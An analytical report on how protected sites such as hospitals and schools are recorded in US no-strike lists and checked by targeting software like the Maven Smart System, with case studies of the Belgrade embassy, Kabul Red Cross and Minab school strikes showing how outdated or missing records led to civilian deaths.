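# Protected emblems, no-strike lists and failure modes in machine-assisted targeting

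## What the law protects, and how a targeting system can know it

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on hospitals, schools, ambulances, aid convoys and museums for as long as they keep their protection. A place or vehicle with this protection is called a protected site. Armed forces have several long-standing ways of recognising protected sites. Treaties define protective emblems, such as the red cross. Militaries keep no-strike lists of places their forces may not attack. Aid and medical groups also send their locations and routes to the armed forces around them, a practice known as notification or deconfliction.

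The United States and a growing number of allied forces now do much of their targeting work with decision-support systems, which gather and merge intelligence, propose or rank targets, and present them to the people who decide. A clinic has the same legal status whether an analyst works from paper maps or machine detections, but that status helps the clinic only if the people approving the strike know about it.

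### General and special protection

The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies chiefly to wars between states. The official text is in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war.

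Article 52 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on civilian objects, which it defines as all objects that are not military objectives. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) restates the two-part test for a military objective: the object must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. Article 52 requires that advantage to exist in the circumstances "ruling at the time". If an army left a barracks ten years ago and the town has since turned it into a clinic, the building fails the test today, even if an old map still marks it as a barracks.

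This general protection covers a bakery, a block of flats or a school. A few categories also have special protection, which is harder to lose. Medical units are the best known, and the Protocol defines them to include blood transfusion centres and pharmaceutical stores as well as hospitals. A hospital keeps this protection unless someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning then goes unheeded. A civilian hospital qualifies for special protection if it belongs to a warring party, if a warring party's authorities recognise and authorise it, or if it is an authorised unit made available by a neutral state, an aid society from such a state or an impartial international humanitarian organisation. A clinic that meets none of these conditions is still a civilian object. Article 53 forbids hostile acts against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage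 of peoples, and it forbids using them to support the military effort.

Article 56 bars attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The exceptions are narrow. A targeting system that checks only whether a facility serves the enemy's war effort will wrongly treat a protected dam as a lawful target if the dam serves that effort.

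Most of the specially protected categories have a sign:

| Protected site | Main treaty basis | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, ambulances and other medical units | Geneva Conventions; Protocol I, Articles 12 and 21 | Red cross, red crescent or red crystal on white |
| Cultural property | Hague Convention of 1954; Protocol I, Article 53 | Blue shield |
| Dams, dykes, nuclear power stations | Protocol I, Article 56 | Three bright orange circles in a row |
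| Civil defence buildings and shelters | Protocol I, Articles 62 and 66 | Blue triangle on orange |
| Schools, homes and other civilian objects | Protocol I, Article 52 | None |

The red crystal is the newest of these, adopted in 2005 through Additional Protocol III. Protocol I provides no sign for ordinary schools or for food convoys as such.

Under Annex I of the Protocol, which contains the technical rules on identification, the right to protection comes from the treaties' substantive articles, and emblems only make it easier to recognise. Under Article 56, a missing sign likewise relieves nobody of the duty to spare dams and power stations. The authorities in charge of a hospital may also regulate how visible its emblem is, so a hospital can have lawful reasons for showing none. An attacker who sees a red cross on a roof therefore has a strong reason to hold fire, but can learn almost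 nothing from a bare roof. Targeting software would misapply the law if it counted the absence of an emblem as evidence for a target.

### What an attacker has to do

Three duties in the Protocol bear directly on targeting. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the objective is a military one and that it has no special protection. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, gives the accepted reading of "feasible" in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy. The word means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. This flexibility is deliberate, and Queguiner, writing for the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that the precaution rules allow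 for inevitable mistakes but are still clear standards of conduct. Because feasibility depends on the circumstances, the duty requires more of planners who have better tools. A planner with an hour to spare can hardly call a search impracticable if it takes a few seconds and would reveal a school.

Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection. The clause specifies no rank or role, so its wording covers the aircrew as well as the planner. Verifying the target before approval is therefore not enough, because new information must also be able to reach someone who can still stop the weapon. A decision-support system helps the attacker meet this duty through deference, meaning that it withholds, flags or stops an attack when there are signs that the object is protected.

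Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, home or church, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Any process for sorting targets makes two kinds of error. It can pass a hospital as something that may be attacked (a missed protected site), or it can withhold a lawful target by treating it as protected (a false hold). In cases of doubt, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to risk a false hold rather than a missed protected site.

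It is debatable how much doubt triggers the presumption, and the United Kingdom reads the rule as requiring substantial doubt. A more basic limit is that the presumption helps only when someone has a doubt, and a wrong record that shows no uncertainty removes it. An analyst whose database labels a school only as part of a naval base has no reason to ask whether a school is being misused. Early findings suggest that roughly this happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile struck on 28 February 2026. In such cases, protection depends on the duty to verify.

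### States outside the Protocol

By 2023, 174 states had joined Additional Protocol I. The United States had not, so the treaty does not bind it. Customary law still does, because it consists of rules that bind states generally, which states follow as a matter of legal obligation. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that runs a centre on the law of war, cites Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law as the basis of the duty to take precautions. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), pairs Articles 57 and 58 of the Protocol with Rules 15 to 20 and several others in the study. Rule 16 is the duty to verify, and Rule 19 is the duty to cancel or suspend.

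The US position on verification is close to the Protocol's, and the two have differed mainly over the presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as first issued in 2015, denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians.

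The Pentagon dropped that position in July 2023. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also mentions a new section on verification and affirms that commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

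The American version still differs from Article 52(3) because it presumes protection in every judgement, whereas the Protocol does so only when there is doubt. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts objected that this requires soldiers to regard their whole environment as civilian and restricts attacks more than the Protocol does. Yet to overcome the presumption, commanders need only an honest and genuine belief that the target is a military objective. That belief cannot rest on speculation, but the manual sets no fixed standard of proof, and what is reasonable depends partly on the time available and the risk to friendly forces. Another commentary in the Lieber Institute series describes a long-standing weakness here, since nobody has settled how much information is needed to rebut the presumption. A program that classifies buildings needs a numerical threshold, which the law does not provide.

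It is a little unclear whether the United States now accepts Article 52(3) as customary law. The manual's wording is cautious, but it notes that the United States accepted identical language in a treaty on mines and described the prohibition there as already part of customary law. Boothby thinks Article 52(3) is customary and reads the manual as moving toward that view. For a building with an outdated military label, the difference between the Protocol and the manual may matter less than the debate suggests, because the label prevents doubt from arising under the Protocol and looks like information that rebuts the presumption of civilian status under the manual.

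Boothby also objects to the manual's treatment of measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (having colleagues attack a plan's assumptions), as good practice beyond what the law requires. Boothby argues that if commanders know that a bias leads to misidentified targets and that a remedy works, applying the remedy is itself a feasible precaution. The argument seems right, and it would extend to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Boothby tentatively suggests, with very fast automated defences in mind, that the duty of good faith also applies to the people who buy, develop and test such systems.

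### The targeting cycle and the Maven Smart System

Militaries describe the path from suspicion to strike as a cycle. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) lists its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts find a possible target, fix its position and track it if it moves. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon and a commander approves the strike. The force then engages the target and assesses the damage, and that assessment may restart the cycle for the same site or a new one.

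The duty to verify must be met before anyone engages, and the duty to cancel lasts as long as someone can still call off the weapon. For a fixed building, the "find" and "fix" steps may have happened years earlier, in which case the "target" step begins from a stored record. The people firing may not be able to catch a mistake either, because, as Hinck and colleagues point out, operators of long-range weapons often have no chance of seeing an emblem at the point of impact.

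The best-documented system that supports this cycle is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. All US combatant commands now use the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

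US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and the number has risen since. These include drone video, satellite imagery, several kinds of radar, intercepted communications and documents. Data fusion means merging such reports into one judgement about an object. Before Maven, analysts did much of this by hand, moving between systems that could not exchange data and sometimes between printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that analysts used 97 per cent of their time to collect data and had 3 per cent left for analysis.

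Users see the result on a single map. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, search satellite pictures and drone feeds, and the screen shows a yellow box around each possible target. The interface also shows the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. Language models let users ask questions in plain words and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can also compile target lists by category and rank them by importance, and that after a strike it can read the damage reports and draw up new lists within minutes.

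People still make several decisions. Analysts validate the labels the models propose. A user picks the weapon and orders the strike, and can do both in the same interface. Officers are supposed to review every target before the order goes out, though Klare cites analysts who fear that at this pace approval could become a formality.

The pace is new. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, more than one every 90 seconds, and the White House counted over 13,000 in the first 38 days. Staff had probably prepared many of the early targets before the war, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on each. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison covers output and staffing but not error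 rates, so it does not show whether Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, as CSIS holds. A cell one-hundredth the size also has far fewer people who might recognise that a target is a hospital.

Much less is public about how Maven handles protected sites. Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities, including target management and computer-vision detections, but none is named for protected sites or no-strike lists. The list is not exhaustive, and target management could well include a no-strike check.

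### Four routes into the system

Information about protected status can enter Maven, or any system like it, in four ways. The most familiar is a register. Someone records a hospital's coordinates and type in advance, and the software compares each proposed target with the entries. This works at any distance and in any weather if someone has made the entry, kept it current and linked it to the target list.

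A sensor can supply the information closer to the time of attack. A camera may pick up a red crescent on a roof, or an image model may recognise a school from its playground. Annex I recommends painting the red part of an emblem over black primer so that infrared devices can detect it. Many protected sites carry no sign, so a system using sensors can identify them only by the building's appearance and the activity around it.

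Notifications come from the people at the site or on the road, or from the authorities responsible for them. Article 12 invites warring parties to tell each other where their medical units are, but a hospital is just as protected if nobody has given notice of its location. A notification can include facts that no image shows, such as the route a convoy will take tomorrow. The office that receives it then has to get that information into the software and on to the crew.

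A digital signal comes from the site or vehicle in machine-readable form. Annex I already provides for similar signals. An ambulance convoy may broadcast its position, route and number of vehicles by radio, and a medical aircraft may carry a radar transponder with a code that the authorities have shared with all parties. The annex also invites states to agree on new signals as technology develops. The current candidate is the digital emblem, a machine-readable and authenticated mark for computer systems and other protected assets.

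## How a no-strike list is built and checked against a target

Public US doctrine describes the no-strike list in more detail than any other way of recording protected status. The rules are in CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. The edition with the most public detail is *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015). Some of it may have changed, since a syllabus for the course that qualifies analysts (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites a July 2024 edition.

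### Who puts a site on the list

Everyone involved in the process has a duty to report protected sites. The military services, intelligence agencies, coalition partners and civilian departments such as the State Department can nominate entries. Commands can also expect other interested parties to contact them by telephone, fax or e-mail. The analytic centre responsible for that kind of site checks that each nomination has the right category code, a five-digit number for the type of facility (43410 for a hospital, 77621 for a museum). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises this work. One of its divisions keeps the data on schools and on diplomatic, religious, cultural and humanitarian sites, and its medical intelligence centre covers hospitals and clinics.

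Each regional command, such as Central Command, then assembles a list for its own area. Its commander approves the list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. Staff first search the US military's intelligence database for every record with one of the core category codes, which gives them a rough list to correct and extend. If a site seems at risk, the command may add it before anyone verifies the entry. Planning software can display the finished list as a layer on a map.

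The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the location of a protected site to be as accurate as that of a target. They also want the database to record the site's boundary, with corner points, as well as its centre. But the no-strike list must contain little more than an identification number, a category code, a name and one coordinate, with a note of how the coordinate was derived. A command can therefore meet the minimum with a list that omits the boundaries.

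### What the list covers

The instruction sorts protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity:

| Category | Facilities |
|---|---|
| I (more sensitive) | Medical facilities; schools, universities and day-care centres; religious, cultural and historical sites; embassies; property of international and non-governmental organisations; refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; dams and dykes; plants that could release toxic chemicals; sites that support human spaceflight |
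| II (less sensitive) | Homes and hotels; markets, stadiums, theatres and parks; power, water and other public services; food storage and processing |

The core search uses Category I codes almost exclusively. A block of flats or a market is a civilian object under the law, but it may not be listed unless the command has chosen to add its type. A building's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is a lawful target, and neither is the lack of an emblem on its roof.

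The restricted target list contains lawful targets that the force may attack only under stated conditions. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, gives examples of these conditions, including a ban on cluster munitions and a duty to consult a particular agency first. Validated targets without conditions go on the joint target list. The no-strike list is not a target list, and commands must keep it separate from the restricted target list. Software that merged the two into a single layer would present a hospital on the no-strike list as a target that may be attacked under certain conditions.

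Commands must compare the lists whenever one changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Target vetting, the review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current, is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of being mischaracterised or may also have a civilian use, because vetting everything would overload the intelligence agencies. That is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but a target labelled wrongly but with high confidence is unlikely to be vetted.

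### Taking a site off

Only the regional commander or a designated representative may change the status of an entry on the no-strike list, unless higher authority decides otherwise. If enemy troops move into a school, for example, staff keep the school's record and add a second one with a "hostile" category code. They log the time and the reason, then move the school from the no-strike list to a target list. Forces may skip these steps if they are under fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent.

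If a school occupied by troops shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, commands should have its protected record removed from the database, leaving only its military one. The analytic centre is supposed to keep the removed entry under review. If that review lapses and the troops leave in the fourteenth month, the pupils will return to a building that the database lists only as a military site.

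### Other forces, and cultural property

Much less is public about the lists of other forces. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, designates the entries. Germany attached a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, to make clear that attacking an entry does not always violate the law, since some entries may be there for policy reasons. If allies exchange lists without the reason for each entry, staff may start to treat all entries, including hospitals, as policy choices that a commander can waive.

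French doctrine from the joint doctrine centre CICDE (2014) describes collateral damage estimation (estimating unintended harm to civilians and their property) as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework. The American instruction similarly describes the estimate as one input among several, which should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

The US categories for cultural property include separate codes for archives, libraries, tombs, shrines, archaeological sites and even monuments on military bases. All of these codes are in Category I. A museum that displays no blue shield can therefore still have an entry if someone has nominated it.

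### The collateral damage estimate

The no-strike list is an input to a procedure that consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there protected sites, civilians or other civilian objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably harm? Is that harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, or does a higher commander need to decide?

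To find out what is within range, the analyst uses a collateral effects radius, which a Pentagon weapons group publishes for each conventional munition. It combines the reach of the weapon's main effect, such as fragments, with an allowance for error called TE90:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

CE90 is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of the weapons should land. TLE90 is the radius around the recorded target position that contains the true position 90 per cent of the time. For illustration, a CE90 of 12 m and a TLE90 of 16 m would give a TE90 of 20 m.

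The analyst measures the effects radius from the aim point or outward from the outline of the target. If no protected site or other civilian object is inside the resulting area, the estimate is "low" and the attack may go ahead under the conditions of that level. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves up a level:

- Level 1 uses one radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
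- Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon.
- Level 3 specifies the warhead and, if it helps, a delayed fuze.
- Level 4 generally requires the weapon to explode underground or inside the target building, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments.
- Level 5 estimates casualties.

Under the 2015 edition, the decision went to a higher level if the estimate exceeded a casualty limit set for the operation. The US dropped that limit from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The publication also quotes Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who argues that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable.

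Analysts start with the no-strike list to find objects near a target, but they must also search imagery for protected sites missing from the list and count every building that people could use. The imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver. Analysts would still count an unlisted clinic beside a depot as a building, but one who mistook it for offices might badly underestimate how many people were inside.

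This safeguard works for buildings near the target but does much less for a protected building mistaken for the target itself, because the analysis starts from the assumption that the target was correctly identified and then examines the area around it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so the most elaborate part of the procedure addresses the less common cause.

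The estimate also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and passers-by. The instruction does not require an estimate for direct fire from aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. It is not clear how accurate the estimates are in practice. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a 2010 Joint Staff study and a 2018 follow-on both called for checking them against real-world data. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

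### The distance check as an algorithm

Without the weapon tables, the check comes down to a comparison of distances. For each proposed aim point, the software would do the following:

1. Look up r, the radius of the weapon's effects.
2. Retrieve every no-strike entry in the surrounding area.
3. For each entry, calculate d, the shortest distance from the aim point to the protected area. If the aim point is inside the area, d is zero.
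4. Flag a conflict if d ≤ r + kσ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the location error, and k is a safety factor that sets how cautious the check is. If errors are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, with σ measured along each axis, a k of about 2.15 gives a circle that contains the true position 90 per cent of the time, the same confidence level as TE90. But TE90 covers only the weapon and the target, and σ should also include the error in the hospital's recorded position.

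Suppose a hospital's entry is a single point at its front gate. Someone proposes an aim point 100 m away, mistaking one of the hospital's wards for a depot. The weapon has an r of 50 m, and kσ is 20 m. Every number is correct, but because 100 m is more than the combined 70 m, the software finds no conflict and passes a strike that would hit patients.

If the point is replaced with an outline of the hospital grounds, the ward is inside it, so d is zero and the software flags a conflict.

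Another option is to keep the point and raise k, but the protected area would then still be centred on the gate instead of following the hospital's outline. To reach this ward, the threshold would have to rise from 70 m to 100 m, which doubles the area in which the check blocks attacks. Much of that area may be across the street, where the extra flags would be false holds, and the check would still pass a strike on a ward 110 m from the gate.

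A distance d of zero also calls for a different response from a distance of, say, 40 m. If a lawful target is 40 m from a clinic's wall, planners can choose a smaller weapon, which reduces the effects radius r until the conflict disappears. When d is zero, no choice of weapon removes the conflict. The target may itself be the protected site, so someone has to recheck the identification. A program that treats both cases as collateral damage problems could lead its users to look for a smaller weapon instead of rechecking what the target is.

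### How the check fails

The comparison is simple enough that software will rarely get it wrong. The failures come from the records:

- A site may have no entry. The software then returns "no conflict", exactly as it would for an empty field. Gaps are unlikely to be random, because the instruction has analysts look for protected sites around known targets first. Where there is no target list or designated search area, they start with the national capital and work down to the smallest towns. A target that comes up suddenly in a small town may be in an area that nobody has searched.
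- The location may be wrong. This produces two errors at once, a missed protected site at the real address and a false hold at the recorded one. DIA checks specifically for inaccurate city-centre coordinates, which could arise when someone knows which town a clinic is in but not which street.
- The entry may be a point when the site covers an area. An outline can fail in the same way if it follows the walls of the main building and leaves out the annexe.
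- Names or identifiers may not match. DIA also looks for sites with several identification numbers and for numbers paired with the wrong name. If a hospital has two records under two spellings, an analyst may correct one and leave the other. Matching by number has a further trap, because a clinic on a military base may share the base's number and differ only in its category code or a suffix.
- A site may be on both lists. This can be a clerical slip, but the removal procedure itself creates paired records, one protected and one hostile. Software needs a rule for such pairs, and the legal presumption in cases of doubt favours holding the strike until a person has resolved the conflict.
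- Temporary and moving sites may never get an entry. The two categories apply only to facilities, and the automated search finds only records with coordinates. A field hospital in tents may open and close between updates, and the d of an aid convoy changes by the minute.

A correct entry can go out of date, as apparently happened at Minab, and a correct list may not reach the crew, as happened at Kunduz.

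### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), a briefing by the diplomat Thomas Pickering, contains the US government's explanation to China. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave Congress much the same account a month later.

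The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav agency for military procurement. The CIA had its street address but no coordinates, and none of the three maps its officers used showed the building. An officer estimated its position from the street numbers of known buildings about a mile away, wrongly assuming that parallel streets shared a numbering pattern. The position the officer arrived at was the embassy's, about 300 m from the headquarters.

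The no-strike check should have caught this. China had moved its embassy in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had updated the targeting databases, which still placed the embassy at its old address some four miles away (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). In the distance check, d came out at more than 6 km when its true value was zero, an error too large for any realistic safety factor to cover.

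Several databases listed the old address, which seemed to confirm it. Pickering explained that the builders of the target and "no-hit" databases had not worked independently, so the same outdated record appeared in each. The review at US European Command was also circular, because it compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry for the same target, and they matched. The correct address was in the phone book, and some officials knew it, but no reviewer asked them.

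One intelligence officer suspected that the procurement agency was in a different building, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again on the day of the bombing, when the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Naples thought the officer meant that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters, and neither they nor the officer suspected that it was an embassy.

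Tenet told Congress that it is impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world, and that these databases existed to catalogue targets, not places to avoid. He said their upkeep was often the first activity cut when resources were tight. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary, considered the no-strike concept sound but the data inadequate, and wanted databases accurate enough to catch human mistakes. If Tenet was right about the upkeep, better data cannot be the whole remedy, and the check also needs a source that does not copy from the target database, which in this case could have been a colleague who had visited the embassy.

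Hamre also suggested that target folders should describe how the analyst located the target, which seems the more transferable fix. Reviewers saw precise coordinates with no sign that they were based on a guess about house numbers, and Hamre thought senior officers would have questioned the location if they had known.

It is hard to say how rare such errors were. Hamre knew of no other case among more than 900 targets in which planners had put a legitimate target in the wrong building. But the campaign had produced 30 instances of unintended damage, and at the time of the testimony the Pentagon had not explained 14 of them.

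### Kabul, 2001

In Kabul, the missing information was who was using a building. On 16 October 2001, nine days into the American air campaign in Afghanistan, a US Navy F/A-18 dropped 1,000-pound bombs on a compound of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). ICRC (2001) reported that two bombs fell on the compound shortly after 1 p.m., wounding a guard and directly hitting one of its five buildings. Each roof had a large red cross on a white background.

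According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Inadvertently Strikes ICRC Warehouses* (2001), the buildings were among several warehouses that US forces had targeted because the Taliban stored military equipment there. Observers had seen military vehicles nearby, and US forces did not know that the Red Cross was using any of the warehouses. Likely targets surrounded the compound, which made the mistake easier. A Red Cross representative told reporters that these included four Taliban military bases (Daily Bruin, 2001).

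This looks like a missing entry, made worse by the way planners had grouped the buildings into one target. When planners treat a row of similar warehouses as a single military store, they apply evidence about some of the warehouses to all of them. On paper, the 2015 instruction addresses both problems. It puts the property of aid organisations in Category I, and it requires analysts to outline protected buildings on a military installation as separate facilities and to assume that they still have their protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. But analysts can apply the second rule only after learning that one of the buildings is different.

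On 26 October, ten days later, US aircraft bombed the Red Cross warehouses in Kabul again. The organisation's press release, reprinted in ICRC's *Afghanistan, Operation “Enduring Freedom”*, gives the size of the cross on each roof as 3 m by 3 m. Dawn's *ICRC fails to deliver food* (2001) reported that the raid destroyed three warehouses and that the organisation had to halt food distribution the next day. Dawn described this strike, too, as inadvertent. By then the Pentagon had named the Red Cross as a user of the site in a press release, so headquarters had the information. Either it had not become an entry that planners checked, or the check did not stop the attack.

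## Out-of-date and unconnected records: the Minab school strike of 2026

In Kabul, US aircraft bombed the Red Cross warehouses again ten days after headquarters learned who was using them. A similar failure in the Iranian city of Minab lasted far longer. An American intelligence analyst apparently noticed in 2019 that a building listed as a naval facility had become a school, but nobody corrected the record, and a US missile destroyed the building seven years later.

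The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most of what follows comes from press reports that cite unnamed officials. Letters from US senators add little independent evidence, because they largely repeat those reports.

### The strike and its toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base. It was in session on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite imagery. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers phoned parents to collect their children. Some pupils were still waiting when explosions struck at least five buildings in the compound and brought down the school.

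ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by the Oman Observer, reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Two people gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account.

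The number of missiles that hit the school is less clear. AP could not establish it. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, gives two. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, describes three, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. The number matters because of the duty to cancel an attack. If time passed between the impacts, someone watching the first might have been able to stop the rest.

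The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and AP gives the group's full range as 157 to 168. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian officials have said at least 175. AP reports Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, while CNN reports it as the number of children, with 14 adults also killed. Some of the variation between tolls may come from someone mistaking a total for a count of children.

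### A school with a military record

The school building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

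Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). AP also places it inside the same walled compound as the Guard base, and some of its pupils were the children of Guard officers. None of this made the school a lawful target, since no public account describes any military use of it after the conversion. The base's proximity is relevant to how much harm a strike on the base may lawfully do to the school.

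The Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, whose officers then produced coordinates for the strike. According to the New York Times story in Oman Observer, officers should verify a target with newer imagery when the agency's data is old. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and this may help to explain why the record received so little attention.

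DIA keeps such records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the authoritative US register of foreign military facilities, which planners use to develop targets. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

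The analyst's 2019 remark went into one of the unconnected tools, where analysts could have read it, but a planner who opened MIDB would have seen the site listed only as a naval facility. Such a note would have reached the planners only if someone had copied it across by hand.

DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with an automated system called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System. The replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. A newer database could remove the need for copying by hand, but only if the remaining tools feed into it. It would also need a rule for cases where an analyst's remark contradicts the official code. Without one, the contradiction could go unresolved in MARS, as it did when the remark and the code were in separate systems.

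The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence and sports field had appeared, so its age does not fully explain the error. Planners may have had a picture of a school and read it as a base because the record led them to expect one.

### Why the no-strike check could not help

Staff search the same database for protected sites and for military facilities, so a single wrong category code both puts the school among the possible targets and keeps it off the no-strike list. When staff compare the two lists, they find no conflict because the school is on only one of them.

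The distance check cannot help either when a site has no entry, because a larger safety margin or a better outline of the grounds only adjusts an existing entry.

No public account states whether the school had its own no-strike entry. A US official told AP that target developers did not know the building was a school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to military experts, the building would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Both statements suggest that the school had no entry, or none that planners saw.

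The collateral damage estimate might have offered another chance to notice the school. If the 2015 limit on the age of imagery still applied and staff followed it, someone had a current image of the compound. But they would have examined it for what stood near the target, and they had already accepted the school as part of the target.

Wes Bryant, a former official in a Pentagon office for preventing civilian harm, told AP that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on updating it. A better-kept list could have saved the school if the school's entry had come from a source outside MIDB, and the school's website would have been enough. The no-strike list would then have contradicted MIDB, and someone would have had to find out which was right.

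### Revalidation, vetting and the age warnings

The Decoder reports that analysts looked at the building several times without updating the database. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

The word "revalidated" may explain how this could happen. In US doctrine, target validation is a check of whether attacking the target as described would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. Vetting covers whether the description is accurate. An officer can therefore correctly validate a target listed as a naval facility every year, even though the building is a school. Just Security notes that a military lawyer working from DIA's classification would not have found the error either.

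Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it asked for vetting. Even if it did, reviewers who consulted only MIDB would have found no discrepancy in the record, much as the reviewers of the Belgrade target found none in 1999.

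Only the formal review, known as vetting, is optional. Just Security interprets US targeting doctrine as requiring current data and a review of all sources of intelligence, even when no one orders vetting. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Minab was a fixed site that commercial satellites could photograph, and the war followed weeks of planning, so a new check appears to have been feasible.

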